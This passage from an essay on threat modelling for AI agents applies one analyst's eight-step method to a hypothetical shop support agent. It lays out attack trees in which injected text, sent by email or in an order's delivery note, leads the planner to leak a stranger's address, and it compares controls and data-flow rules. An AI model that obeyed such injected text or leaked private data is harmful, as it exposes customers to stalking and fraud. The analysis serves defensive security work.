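His procedure has eight steps. In the first three, the analyst maps the system to the zones, lists the entry points in each, and traces realistic attacks from one zone to the next. In the next three, the analyst turns the most dangerous attacks into attack trees, labels each point in a tree with an entry from OWASP's agentic list, and chooses controls. In the last two, the analyst asks what would happen if each control failed, and looks for sessions that combine private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. The shop's agent has all three in every session and could hardly answer a customer without them, so the owner has to limit the private data to the customer's own.

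Schneider suggests identifying the goals of attacks by treating every agent as a villain and writing what it wants as a user story, the format developers use to describe what ordinary users want. For the shop, one story might be "As a hijacked support agent, I want to send a stranger's address to a customer, so that he can find her."

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it below. Some conditions must all hold (AND), and for others one is enough (OR). For the address theft, the tree might look like this:

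- Hostile text reaches the planner, either in an email that gets past the classifier or in a delivery note on the attacker's own order.
- The planner obeys it.
- The order lookup returns a stranger's order.
- The reply tool sends the result to the attacker.

All four lines must hold, and the first offers the attacker a choice. If the steps are independent, the chances along an AND multiply, and at an OR the attacker takes the better branch. Schneider's slides use a classifier that blocks about 85% of injections as an illustration. Suppose also that the planner obeys one hostile text in 50, and that the last two steps always work, as they did before the owner introduced the login. Then:

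- by email: 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.003, or 0.3%
- by delivery note: 1 × 0.02 = 0.02, or 2%

The attacker will place a cheap order and use the delivery note, which the classifier doesn't check. The attacker's best chance of success is 2% with or without the classifier, so the classifier provides no protection against this attacker. If it also checked lookup results, that chance would fall to 0.3%. The login rule is more effective because it makes the third line impossible, which reduces the whole product to zero.

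The figures are invented, and the steps may not be independent, since wording mild enough to pass a classifier may also work less often on a planner. But the comparison between the controls doesn't depend much on the exact values. The tree's main advantage over a list of flagged flows is that it lets the owner see which controls are useful, which the list can't do.

The sixth step connects the tree to an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company publishes AIUC-1, a standard of about fifty requirements for agents. In May 2026, OWASP matched these requirements to the ten risks on its agentic list. One requirement, to prevent unauthorised actions by an agent, is a main answer to six of the risks. OWASP warns that a matching requirement is relevant but may not be sufficient, and it identified eight gaps in the standard. The standard also changes every quarter. Schneider found that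 OWASP's table still cited a requirement that the company had since retired, so an analyst has to check each requirement's number before citing it.

Schneider presents this as an addition to traditional threat modelling and says that STRIDE still works for individual parts. His talk even ends with a checklist, in which the analyst goes through every crossing between zones, including the one from memory back to planning, and counts any question without a "yes" as a gap. That rule needs correcting, because "yes" is the bad answer to several of the questions, including whether poisoned memory survives from one session to the next.

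### Whether questions about flows and loops are enough

A defender of the five questions can reply that they already cover composition, since only the first three are about individual parts. The fourth is about how data moves between parts, and the fifth is about circuits. Schneider's closing checklist supports this reply, since most of its questions are about flows and a loop.

The reply is weaker if the analyst uses the shop's original rule, which examined one arrow at a time. The rule flagged the order lookup and the reply tool separately, so a person had to notice what the two could do together. It didn't flag the arrow from the reply tool to customers' emails, where the address leaves the shop, because that arrow leads down to level 0.

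A second mark fixes this gap, as ACaM's separate marks for secrets and outsiders' text suggest. Let K be the set of parts that hold private data or can be reached from a part that does. The analyst also flags an arrow (u, v) if u is in both K and the tainted set T, and v is outside the shop's control.

In the shop, private data starts in the order database and the customer notes. Both belong to the big loop, so K contains all thirteen of the loop's parts, the same ones as T. Only one arrow in the diagram leads to a part outside the shop's control, the one from the reply tool to customers' emails. The rule therefore flags exactly the place where a stranger's address could leak, without anyone having to imagine the attack first. After the owner's changes, the arrow is still flagged, but only the customer's own data can travel along it.

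Asking about loops also helps reviewers find some bad combinations, such as the ten refunds in a row that each stayed within the limit. Timing problems are harder to find, because a diagram of a single run shows nothing wrong when two runs refund the same order at once.

So the reply works only where the analyst has drawn the arrows along which harm travels. An analyst could easily have left out the arrow for the Microsoft Teams service in EchoLeak or the shared cache at Cline. Schneider's analyst also begins with a map of the architecture and may omit the same arrow. A scenario can still help, because someone who asks how they would get a stolen file out of the company may think of the Teams service even though nobody drew it.

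With scenarios, people find only the threats they happen to think of, a weakness Hernan and colleagues had already seen in brainstorming. Following arrows depends less on imagination, but the resulting list puts a harmless database query next to a refund. The shop's system is small enough for the owner to do both, by flagging the flows first and then writing an attack story for each. That makes eleven stories, counting the new arrow. If a story can't end in harm, the owner can leave that flow until last.
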